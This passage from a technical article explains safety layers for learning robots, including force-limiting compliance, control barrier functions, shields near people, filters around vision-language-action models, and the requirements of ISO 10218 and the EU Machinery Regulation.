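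Adding a filter after training can also lower performance. The agents trained with no filter and no penalty lost about 10% of their score when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter on. These agents kept flying at the limits and the filter kept pushing them back, which made their motion jerky. On a real drone with the filter on, a policy trained without filter or penalty scored 263.5 out of 375, while the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1. A policy trained without the filter but with a strong penalty for violations scored 311.7, so most of this gap was due to the lack of any safety signal in training.

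In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid trained with a safety filter and a matching reward term learned to avoid obstacles and climb stairs, then did both in the real world with the filter removed. The filter used a control barrier function, a formula that restricts motion towards a limit more tightly as the limit gets closer. The result shows that an agent can learn a constraint well enough for particular tasks, but without the filter, nothing corrects the policy in situations that training did not cover.

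In contact tasks, a designer would seldom want to remove the layer. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the methods they surveyed mostly output poses, forces or stiffnesses for a compliant controller to carry out, instead of raw motor torques. Such a policy depends on its controller by design. In the running example, the agent has learned to request 3 centimetres per second to press with 12 newtons. Without the layer, the same request would drive the hand 6 millimetres into the surface before the agent's next decision and produce 300 newtons.

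Retuning the layer is a more likely mistake. If an engineer doubles k_f after training to make the arm gentler, the same request produces only 6 newtons, and a clip that needs 10 no longer goes in. If the engineer halves k_f, the request produces 24 newtons. Doubling k_a along with k_f restores the 12 newtons but also doubles the hand's speed in open air. The steady force is the free speed divided by k_f, so once k_f has changed, no choice of k_a can keep both the force and the free speed at their old values. The engineer therefore has to test the policy again after any change to these constants, and probably retrain it.

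### Blocked exploration and usable data

A safety layer could also prevent the agent from discovering the best solution. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance the agent eventually reaches. Intuitively, blocking an action does not reduce final performance if the best safe policy would never use it. In the paper's experiments, agents with a filter performed as well as or better than agents without one, and there were no violations in two tasks over five training runs.

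The theorem's condition is hard to meet, because a layer seldom permits every safe action. The 20-newton force ceiling, for example, blocks a 30-newton push that the clip could safely withstand. Krasowski and colleagues add that an agent without a layer may sometimes learn more about how the system behaves, because it also observes the results of unsafe actions.

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated six-jointed arm to reach a goal near a moving person. In some runs, a shield slowed or stopped the arm whenever it could not verify that the next motion was safe. With random goals, the agents with and without the shield both ended at a success rate of about 65%. The unshielded agent learned slightly faster but hit the person in about a fifth of all episodes.

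In a second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded agent collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later. Each collision ended the episode, so the agent had few chances to explore beyond the person, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded agent learned to go round the person. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large penalty for collisions and faster decisions, but neither helped. The person's movements came from a single recording with randomised position and timing, so the experiment doesn't show how often a shield would help in other settings.

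A force-limiting layer probably helps the agent learn through the same mechanism. When hard contacts cut episodes short, the agent gets little experience of the final millimetres of an insertion, which it most needs to practise. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that ending episodes at the first violation prevented their unfiltered agents from learning the task at all, so they let those agents continue after violations. That is possible in simulation, but a real robot can't continue an insertion after cracking the housing.

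Even with that allowance, the unfiltered agents without a penalty broke the limits in 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for agents trained with the filter. These agents also needed 2.5 times as many steps as the filtered ones to reach a score of 200. The filter's predictions made each simulated step about five times slower, which cancelled the saving in computing time. On a real arm, the layer runs while the robot moves, so fewer steps mean less robot time and fewer contacts that could damage a part.

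## Designing a safety wrapper for a learned policy

The compliant layer limits how hard a robot presses on whatever it touches. It does not protect against a policy program that crashes mid-motion, a command the arm cannot carry out, or a forearm that knocks a glass off the table. Engineers handle these hazards with other components, which form a safety wrapper together with the compliant layer.

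### The parts and their order

The table lists the wrapper's parts in the order a velocity command passes through them from the policy to the motors. The last three parts are outside this chain and take over when something goes wrong.

| Part | Hazard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | A command is late or missing | Substitutes a safe command |
| Command check | A command is invalid, too large or impossible to carry out | Rejects or caps it |
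| Smoothing | Commands are jerky | Blends each command with earlier ones |
| Compliance | Contact force is too high | Adds the force term |
| Workspace and joint limits | The hand leaves its work area, or a joint nears its end stop | Removes the outward motion |
| Safety filter | The arm is about to hit a known object or a person | Changes the command as little as possible |
| Final speed and acceleration limits | The arm moves too fast, for whatever reason | Scale the command down |
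| Monitor | The attempt has gone wrong in a way the other parts cannot correct | Ends the episode |
| Fallback motion | The robot cannot safely continue | Stops the arm or withdraws it |
| Emergency stop | Another part has failed | Halts the robot until a person restarts it |

The order matters because a later part can undo an earlier one. Suppose the hand moves at 0.25 metres per second towards the edge of its workspace, where a limit cuts the command to zero. If a smoothing filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds comes after the limit, it blends the zero with earlier commands, and the hand coasts another 2.5 centimetres. Smoothing should therefore come before any limit that changes from moment to moment. A fixed speed cap still holds after the filter, since an average of values below the cap is also below the cap. ContactRL's program smooths the velocity and then caps the energy. An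 acceleration limit at the end of the chain causes the same problem if it restricts braking, which is another reason for the one-way rule in the clip experiment.

Compliance can also let the hand cross a position limit. With the constants of the running example, a 20-newton push adds 5 centimetres per second to the commanded velocity. If a filter has just stopped the hand at the edge of a forbidden region, the push can still move it across, so the filter has to act on the combined velocity. An impedance controller outputs a force, so the filter can't come after it and has to act on the target pose instead. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the same push moves the hand 2 centimetres past its target, so the designer has to enlarge the forbidden region by at least that much.

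Putting the filter last also has a drawback: an arm that does not yield at the boundary can trap someone's hand. A designer may therefore want the arm to yield on contact with a person, even when the boundary protects an object.

Position limits can interfere with each other. Where two walls meet at a sharp angle, a program that turns the command away from one wall can point it toward the other. Enforcing both limits in a single calculation avoids this.

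### A control barrier function at a wall

A control barrier function is a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The filter lets h fall, but only at a rate proportional to what remains:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Near the boundary the permitted rate shrinks towards zero, so h never becomes negative. The filter on approach energy described earlier has the same form, with h as the unused part of the energy cap.

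For a hand approaching a wall, let h be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it. Then dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α·h

This speed limit falls in proportion to the distance. With α at 10 per second, the value that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *VLSA*, the limit is 1 metre per second at 10 centimetres and 5 centimetres per second at 5 millimetres. A hand approaching at 5 centimetres per second is therefore not slowed until it is 5 millimetres away. From there, the distance shrinks to 1.8 millimetres after 0.1 seconds and 0.25 millimetres after 0.3 seconds, but never reaches zero.

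In three dimensions, the filter looks for the permitted velocity closest to the request u. If n is the direction pointing straight away from the wall, the answer is

u_safe = u + max(0, −α·h − n·u)·n

The filter changes a command only by adding velocity away from the wall. If the hand is 1 centimetre away and the policy requests 20 centimetres per second towards the wall and 20 along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 10 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. With several obstacles, there is usually no direct formula for the correction, so a small optimisation program finds the command closest to the policy's request that satisfies every condition.

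The guarantee depends on the distance being accurate and the arm following its commands. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) state in *VLPSA* that a velocity filter protects a real arm only if the arm's inner loop follows the commanded velocity well enough. In the wall example, the filter may require a deceleration of α·v, where v is the speed at which it first intervenes. At 0.5 metres per second, this is 5 metres per second squared, the maximum deceleration of the arm in the earlier example.

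Timing matters as much. If the filter updates once every period T, each update multiplies the hand's remaining distance to the wall by 1 − α·T. With α at 10 per second, the distance halves at each update at 20 hertz. At 5 hertz the factor is −1, so a hand 5 millimetres in front of the wall would end up 5 millimetres behind it. If the filter updates very fast but acts on old readings, the total delay must stay below 1/(e·α), or about 37 milliseconds, to avoid overshooting the wall (e is about 2.718).

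The force law in the clip experiment satisfies a barrier condition of its own. Let h be F_max − F, the unused part of the force ceiling. On a surface of stiffness K, the force rises at a rate K·v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ (α/K)·(F_max − F)

The law never commands more than k_f·(F_max − F), so it meets the condition with α equal to k_f·K, or 125 per second on the example surface. Like the earlier calculation of the ceiling, this one leaves out the arm's mass.

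Force is harder to limit with a general-purpose filter. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that the equations of motion change abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, and that a single smooth barrier function often does not remain valid across these changes. The filters for large models described below therefore constrain distances, and the controller beneath them has to limit force.

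A distance filter must also exclude the part the robot is supposed to touch. If the filter treated the housing as an obstacle, the clip would never reach it. If the filter also placed the surface 5 millimetres too far out, h would be negative at contact, and the filter would command a retreat at 5 centimetres per second.

### How a shield keeps a stop available

A shield takes a more cautious approach: it lets the robot move only while a verified way to stop remains. The one that Thumm and Althoff used to protect a simulated person works as follows:

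1. Every 200 milliseconds, the agent outputs a new target for the joints, and the program plans a gentle trajectory towards it.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the program takes the next short piece of this trajectory and attaches a full stop to it. The stop follows the same path but brakes much harder.
3. The program calculates all the space that the arm would sweep until it stands still, and all the space that the person could reach in that time.
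4. If the two do not overlap, the arm carries out the short piece. If they overlap, the arm carries out the stop that the program verified in an earlier step.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Each piece of motion the program approves comes with a verified stop, so the arm can always stop safely, even if every later check fails.

No one can predict a person's movements exactly, so Thumm and Althoff bounded them. They assumed that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from a safety standard, and enclosed each body part in a capsule that grows with time. A robot joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs at least 0.2 seconds to stop at the shield's braking limit of 10 radians per second squared. A person can cover 40 centimetres in that time, so the arm has to begin braking while the person is still well out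 of reach.

The shield prevented every collision with a moving robot. But in about 10% of episodes with random goals, the simulated person walked into the stopped arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as safe. Another quarter of episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way. The proof assumes that the person's joint positions are known to within a fixed error and that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly.

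Stopping is a good fallback in open air, but an arm that stops in contact keeps pressing. Contact tasks therefore need a fallback that releases force, such as a zero velocity command with the force law still active. In the running example, the contact force then decays with a time constant of 8 milliseconds.

### From no contact to limited energy

A rule that forbids contact with a moving robot makes close cooperation slow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), which Thumm and Althoff wrote with three colleagues, relaxes the rule. Its program, the SARA shield, keeps the intended motion and the attached stop but allows contact if the arm's energy is low enough. A motion passes if one of these statements is true for every robot link, every body part and every moment until the stop:

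- The link cannot reach the body part.
- The link can reach the body part but cannot clamp it, and the link's energy is below the limit for a free body part.
- The link may clamp the body part, but its energy is below the limit for clamping.

The program rules out clamping if the person cannot be between the link and a fixed surface or another link. It also rules out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part or the link is moving away from the surface. The test has to cover every point on the link, because the nearest point on a rotating link can move away from a table while another point moves toward it.

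The energy limits depend on the shape of the part that strikes. The table gives the limits for a hand.

| Shape | Clamped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J |

In one of the tests, the effective mass at the contact point was 4.26 kilograms. For that mass, the two limits for an edge correspond to speeds of about 10 and 42 centimetres per second, so the arm can move about four times as fast if a hand is known to be free.

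The limits protect against different harms. They allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy permitted for a blunt surface, because the two values come from different sources. The blunt values come from the standard for robot installations, which sets cautious limits, while the sharp values for free contact come from a study of skin injury. The injury values are based on the skin of dew claws, which the framework assumes is similar to human skin. A designer who wants to avoid pain as well as injury should apply the blunt limit to every shape.

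To measure the gain in speed, the researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings beside a simulated arm. With a blunt hand, the arm covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered without protection. This fell to 82.3% when the program treated every possible contact as clamping. The arm covered 59.2% under the 2022 rule and 38.5% under a constant cap of 250 millimetres per second. The people had worked beside a stationary robot, so they might have behaved differently around a moving one. But a test with a real moving arm gave similar results, with 93.7% for the SARA shield and 55.9% for the 2022 rule.

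Two physical experiments tested the energy limits. In the clamping experiment, the arm pressed tools of four shapes against a certified measuring device that imitated five body parts, and the researchers took five measurements for each combination. Every impact force stayed within its limit. The researchers entered the body part's position by hand, so the experiment did not test whether the arm could find a person. A separate program used a force sensor to limit the sustained force after impact, and it reacted within 100 milliseconds.

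In the free-contact tests, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, with energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules. The energy the pendulum received, measured by the height of its swing, was below the limit at every mass. At higher speeds it was far below, possibly because the collision was not fully elastic. If a moving mass hits an equal mass at rest and the two move on together, the struck one receives only a quarter of the original energy. The pendulum results therefore do not prove that the arm's own energy was below the limit.

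The framework's guarantee assumes that a sensor measures the person's pose with bounded error and delay, that the arm follows its trajectory within a known error, and that the program has a model of every surface that could cause clamping. The framework also lowers the assumed human speed to 1.6 metres per second and assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact. It needs this last assumption because a 0.6-kilogram hand moving at that speed carries 0.77 joules, which is more than the blunt limit even if the robot is stationary.

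### When a contact task goes wrong

An emergency stop is too drastic for the everyday failures of a learning robot. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues point out that it acts only at the robot's extreme limits, interrupts the whole training session and needs a person to reset it. Their milder fail-safe checks reach, joint speed and contact force. The arm holds still for one step if a command is unreachable or too fast, and the episode ends if the contact force is too high.

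The order of these checks can let excessive force go undetected. In the published algorithm, if a command fails either of the first two checks, the step ends before the program compares the force with its limit. If an arm jams while the policy keeps requesting unreachable poses, the arm can hold its position and keep pressing without ending the episode. Checking the force first would prevent this.

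The fail-safe let the arm train with little supervision, but it did not prevent hard contact. During 20,000 steps of training to fit a metal ring with 0.2 millimetres of clearance, the force exceeded its limit 34 times on average with an admittance controller and 45 times with a controller that combined position and force feedback. With a pulley that fit more tightly but was slightly flexible, the counts were 4 and 26. In simulation, penalizing the agent for breaking the safety limits reduced collisions by 1% to 53%, depending on how many controller settings it could adjust.

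In 2018, Vecerik and colleagues ended an episode if the hand left the workspace or rotated too far. The 2016 bounding sphere instead redirected the command and let the episode continue. Redirecting wastes less robot time, but ending the episode makes more sense when the hand is so far off that the attempt is unlikely to succeed. The program then has to bring the arm back, and this reset needs the same protection as the policy, because a planned path to the starting position can drag a half-inserted clip sideways.

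A monitor at the hand also misses contact further up the arm. Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, detected contact anywhere on a seven-joint Franka arm without sensors on its surface. Their program calculates how the arm's momentum should change under the motor torques and gravity, and attributes any other change to external force. It then subtracts the effect of the force measured at the hand, where contact is part of the task. If the remaining torque at any joint exceeds 1.5 newton-metres, the program registers contact elsewhere on the arm.

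The arm does not stop when this happens. It has more joints than it needs to place its hand, so it can yield at the elbow while the hand continues the task. The program normally uses this extra freedom of movement to hold a preferred posture, but during contact it removes the part of that effort that presses against the obstacle.

Zhu and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to wipe a whiteboard, then put an unfamiliar object on the real board. The policy failed and drove the arm into a plastic bottle someone was holding. The contact force was about a third of the force with an ordinary variable-stiffness controller. When people pushed the arm during wiping, the hand strayed by less than 1 centimetre, compared with up to 4 centimetres with the ordinary controller. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many trials these figures represent.

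Their detector may also be less immediate than they describe. They lowered its gain to prevent jitter, and if the stated value of 1.5 is per second, its estimate of external torque has a time constant of 0.67 seconds. A steady torque of 10 newton-metres would then take about 0.1 seconds to cross the threshold, and one of 2 newton-metres would take 0.9 seconds. The detector would be useful against sustained pressing but too slow to reduce the peak force of an impact.

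If the policy program crashes and the safety layer keeps repeating the last command, a hand moving at 5 centimetres per second continues at that speed until something stops it. A watchdog prevents this by measuring the age of the latest command and substituting zero velocity when it is too old. For a 5-hertz policy, a limit of 400 milliseconds allows one missed command and lets the hand travel 2 centimetres after the last command.

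The force sensor needs a watchdog too, since a reading stuck at zero disables the force law without warning. A working sensor always shows some noise, so a reading that stays exactly constant for many passes suggests the sensor has failed. Separate hardware, such as the motor drives, must supervise the fast loop, because a frozen program cannot check itself.

### Filters around vision-language-action models

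A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motion. Designers cannot foresee everything such a model might do, and retraining it for safety is expensive, so researchers have begun to add safety filters to existing models. Most of the tests below use π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence.

Hu and colleagues developed a filter called AEGIS and a set of 32 simulated scenes called SafeLIBERO, in which everyday objects are in the robot's way. At the start of a task, a vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle. A detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply its shape. The program encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, and a barrier function keeps the two apart. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

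*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS by using five ellipsoids to protect the gripper, wrist and forearm in a single calculation, and by tracking the obstacle in the camera image as it moves. Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and anything it holds. Their program divides the scene into small cells and builds a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle and positive in free space. It checks this function at points spread over the robot's surface, and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points to protect the parts of the surface that it doesn't check.

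| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9%, 31.1% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Mostly moving | 65.6%, 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9%, 8.8% | Higher with the filter |

The filters prevented most collisions with little or no reduction in overall success. Hu and colleagues explain that a policy without a filter often knocks an obstacle over and then cannot reach its target. On the longest tasks, however, success with AEGIS fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, and the policy could not recover. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with still obstacles, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%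 when the filter protected several links.

With Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, a real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes, down from 11 of 16 without it. The arm also completed fewer tasks, 11 instead of 13. The drop in episodes with contact is large, though the samples are small.

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not collide, yet collisions occurred in 31% of episodes. The proof assumes that the program has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid fully encloses it. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes names the wrong object. The program also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove errors, which can cut off part of the obstacle. The proof also does not cover the rest of the arm.

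Better perception would not remove all collisions. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position in one of the moving conditions, the robot still disturbed the obstacle in 18.4% of episodes, compared with 22.4% with camera-based tracking. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, the filter only approximated how the links would move, and each command lasted 50 milliseconds. The barrier condition also ignored the obstacle's speed. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as a measured result, not a guarantee. Wilkinson and colleagues include obstacle motion in their condition, but their guarantee still requires a perception system that never underestimates an obstacle and a held object that does not slip in the gripper.

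The filter that Agarwal and Raghunathan call a shield lacks a shield's verified fallback. If no command satisfies every constraint, the program carries out the policy's original command and records the event. This removes the protection when the arm is already in difficulty, since only then do the constraints conflict. A stopping motion would be safer, but it would also need checking because an obstacle may be moving towards the arm.

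Slow models also complicate the watchdog. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, π0.5 plans ten actions at a time, enough for half a second, and takes 177 milliseconds to plan the next ten. If the program waits until the old actions run out before requesting new ones, a watchdog with a limit of 100 milliseconds will stop the arm after every batch. The designer can either request the next batch early, or set a longer limit and let the arm travel farther after a real failure.

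The filter needs more frequent updates on an obstacle's position when the obstacle moves faster. With obstacles moving at 5 centimetres per second, Agarwal and Raghunathan found little difference between updating every 50 milliseconds and updating once a second. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates obstacles from the policy's internal attention to the image. The paper uses obstacles that finish moving within 1.5 seconds, so that the filter needs a new position at every step.

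Some constraints are hard to write as a distance, such as the order in which a robot should handle objects. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that learn such rules from data and take them as written instructions. In 50 test scenes per task, the learned filters reduced collisions whether they received exact obstacle positions or only images. But with images alone, collision rates remained high in grasping and wiping, the two tasks most similar to the contact work that engineers build compliant layers for.

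## What the layer cannot guarantee, and what counts as a safety function

The safety layer in the clip experiment should usually keep contact forces low, but a safety-rated function has to meet a stricter test. Its makers must work out how each part can fail, make sure that no likely fault leaves people unprotected, and state how often the function may fail dangerously. Most of the layers described so far are research software that has not been assessed this way.

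The UR10e has its own safety limits, and its second strictest preset allows a tool force of up to 120 newtons. A researcher can add a layer with a 20-newton ceiling to protect a fragile part. For a person's safety, though, the researcher can rely only on the robot's own 120-newton limit.

### Harm from a layer that works

Whether a tool cuts depends more on pressure than on force. A force of 20 newtons spread over a square centimetre of skin exerts a pressure of 0.2 newtons per square millimetre. On an edge 10 millimetres long and 0.1 millimetres wide, the same force exerts 20 newtons per square millimetre, a hundred times as much. A hot soldering iron burns skin even with a light touch. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has separate rules for sharp edges and hot surfaces. It forbids sharp edges only as far as the machine's purpose allows, so a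 robot that cuts vegetables can have a blade.

A layer that works correctly can also trap someone. The joint in the earlier example, which presses with 20 newtons at the robot's hand, can squeeze a finger caught between two links 2 centimetres from the joint's axis with 500 newtons. Stopping the arm may make this worse, because the person can no longer push the links apart once the brakes engage. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires an emergency stop to "trigger or permit the triggering of certain safeguard movements" where necessary, such as backing away from a trapped hand.

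Some contact forces never reach the sensors. If a gripper closes on a finger, its two jaws push with equal force in opposite directions. The forces cancel within the gripper, so they don't change the wrist sensor's reading or the arm's joint torques. Only a limit on the gripper's own motor protects the finger.

The force law also has no effect on an object the robot drops. A 2-kilogram part that falls 1 metre lands at 4.4 metres per second with about 20 joules of kinetic energy, 40 times the SARA shield's limit for a blunt blow to the hand. The policy might open the gripper at the wrong moment, or the gripper might lose power. The Machinery Regulation does not allow a held part to fall in either case, so a gripper may need a spring or a valve that keeps it closed without power.

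Stopping a legged robot is itself a hazard. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) notes that humanoids collapse when someone cuts their power. If a 60-kilogram humanoid 1.7 metres tall tips over like a uniform rod, the fall releases about 500 joules and the head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second.

### What functional safety adds

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protection that depends on a control system. An engineer starts with a fault analysis, which identifies how each component can fail and what the robot would then do. The table shows this analysis for the force law, using the constants of the running example. It assumes that the layer uses a wrist sensor and that a second channel estimates the same force from the joint torques.

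| Fault | What the arm does | Does the second channel reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Force reading stuck at zero | Drives into the surface without yielding | Yes, the joint torques rise |
| Force reading frozen at 20 N during contact | Backs away, even after contact has ended | Yes, the joint torques fall |
| Payload entered as 0.5 kg too light | Sinks at 12 mm/s | No, if both channels use the same wrong weight |
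| Control program frozen | Continues at the last velocity | Only if it runs on separate hardware |

With the frozen reading, the layer's yielding motion can itself cause harm. The layer adds 5 centimetres per second away from the surface to every command, so if the agent commands zero velocity, the hand retreats until it meets something behind it. The reading still does not change, so on a surface as stiff as the one in the running example, the force rises by 2,500 newtons per second until the motors reach their limit.

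A second channel makes such failures much rarer, provided that the two channels fail independently. Suppose that each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and that the robot tests both once a day. The rate at which both fail on the same day is then

λ²·T = (10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

where λ is the failure rate of one channel and T is the time between tests. But if 2% of failures affect both channels at once, through a shared power supply for example, these add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Shared causes then account for almost all the remaining risk, so engineers try to give the channels different sensors, processors and power supplies.

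Standards express the required reliability as a *performance level* (PL), from a to e, or as a *safety integrity level* (SIL), where higher numbers are stricter. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of control systems, lists three ways to meet the minimum requirement in the 2025 edition:

- PL d with Category 3, a design in which a single fault does not remove the protection
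- SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault
- SIL 2 with a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The last figure corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 2.3 million hours, or 258 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 arms running day and night could still have almost four such failures a year. Each would leave an arm without that protection, but could lead to an injury only if someone were in danger at the time.

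Testing a finished robot cannot show that its rate of dangerous failures is this low. An engineer would need about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 770 years of continuous running on one robot, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. The 360 gentle handovers in the ContactRL experiment are useful evidence of normal behaviour, but they cover only a tiny fraction of that time.

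Engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the known failure rates of its components. This works for hardware that wears out, but not for software, where errors are present from the first day. Functional safety for software relies on a written specification, review and systematic testing. This process suits a one-line force law but not a neural network, because a reviewer cannot trace the network's weights back to written requirements.

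The designer also has to define a safe state for the robot to enter when it detects a fault. Like the fallback motions described earlier, this state depends on the situation. For example, an arm carrying a heavy part also has to keep its grip.

### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. The 2025 edition mostly sets a separate level for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee. An informative annex to Part 2 lists almost every safety function a robot installation might need, with a default level for each. A designer can choose another level but has to justify it with a more extensive risk assessment. The table gives four of the functions.

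| Function | Required? | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | All hazardous functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Always | The hazardous functions assigned to the protective devices cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Under certain conditions | A protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Always | Speed stays at or below a set value, at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

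The emergency stop has the lowest default level of the four, probably because it works only if a person notices the danger in time. The Machinery Regulation also treats it as a backup to other safeguards.

Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions for the robot itself, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Class I robots, which are weak and slow, usually need only PL b.

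None of the four functions in the table depends on how the robot chose its motion. A reduced-speed function has to keep the arm at or below 250 millimetres per second whether the command comes from a fixed program, a person or a learned policy. The compliant layer in the clip experiment could become a safety-rated force limit, but it would need an independent check on its force readings, separate hardware to monitor its program and a calculated failure rate.

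### Robots that balance actively

ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO found that no existing or planned ISO safety standard covered industrial robots that balance actively. Its standard for driverless trucks excludes them, and its standard for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by mid-2026 ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation. Further rounds of comment and voting normally follow before publication. The draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. It covers legged robots and balancing robots on wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes household robots and robots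 whose travel a person steers entirely. A second part is planned on how to integrate such robots into a workplace.

A safe state is difficult to provide for a humanoid, which can kneel or sit down before its motors lose power but has to keep its balance while doing so. The balance controller is therefore part of the protection and has to keep working when other components have failed. In some humanoids that controller is learned. The Unitree G1 in the *CBF-RL* experiments, for example, climbed stairs under a learned policy. The designer of a robot arm can put all the protection outside the policy, but doing the same for such a humanoid would require a second, conventional balance controller that can take over mid-step.

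### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the new editions of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under a 2006 directive. If a manufacturer follows them, its robot is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on 20 January 2027.

Several of the European Union's requirements bear directly on robots that learn:

- A fault in the hardware or logic of the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation.
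- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if the change could create a hazard.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that works with some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep the data for a year.

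An agent that learned to loosen its own force limit would break the second rule if the change could create a hazard. The law exempts machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. A commercial arm such as Sawyer might not qualify just because a laboratory buys it.

The Regulation is strictest about machine learning that provides the protection itself. It lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. An independent body must assess the conformity of both, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. For a machine, the procedure covers only the built-in system.

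The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. A network that keeps learning after sale clearly fits the phrase, but most manufacturers would freeze a network after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the phrase may cover frozen networks too, since their unpredictability comes from training. On that reading, most machine-learning components that perform a safety function would need independent assessment.

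In a *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone this assessment until at least 24 months after official guidance on it is complete. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. The EU amended the Regulation in 2026 but did not grant the request. The amending articles, printed in full in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, leave the start date and the list of learned safety systems unchanged.

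The amendment, part of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes which law governs AI in machinery. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act.

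Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the move because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgement once did. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that studies occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The timing alone should not leave a gap, since the new deadline is the date the AI Act's own high-risk rules for such products take effect.

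These rules favour keeping protection outside the learned part but do not require it. A manufacturer that limits force and speed with a fixed program avoids the compulsory independent assessment for learned safety systems. The Omnibus adds another incentive, because it treats an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only purposes such as performance or convenience. With independent limits in place, a manufacturer can argue that a bad command from the policy endangers no one, although this argument is much weaker if the policy controls a knife.

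Some protection is hard to provide without a learned component. A shield that slows the arm near people has to detect them, and camera systems often use a neural network to do this. The fixed part of the shield can calculate the stopping distance correctly, but it cannot compensate for a person the network has missed.

### Injuries, investigations and lawsuits

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how differently robots can cause harm. They are examples and not a complete record.

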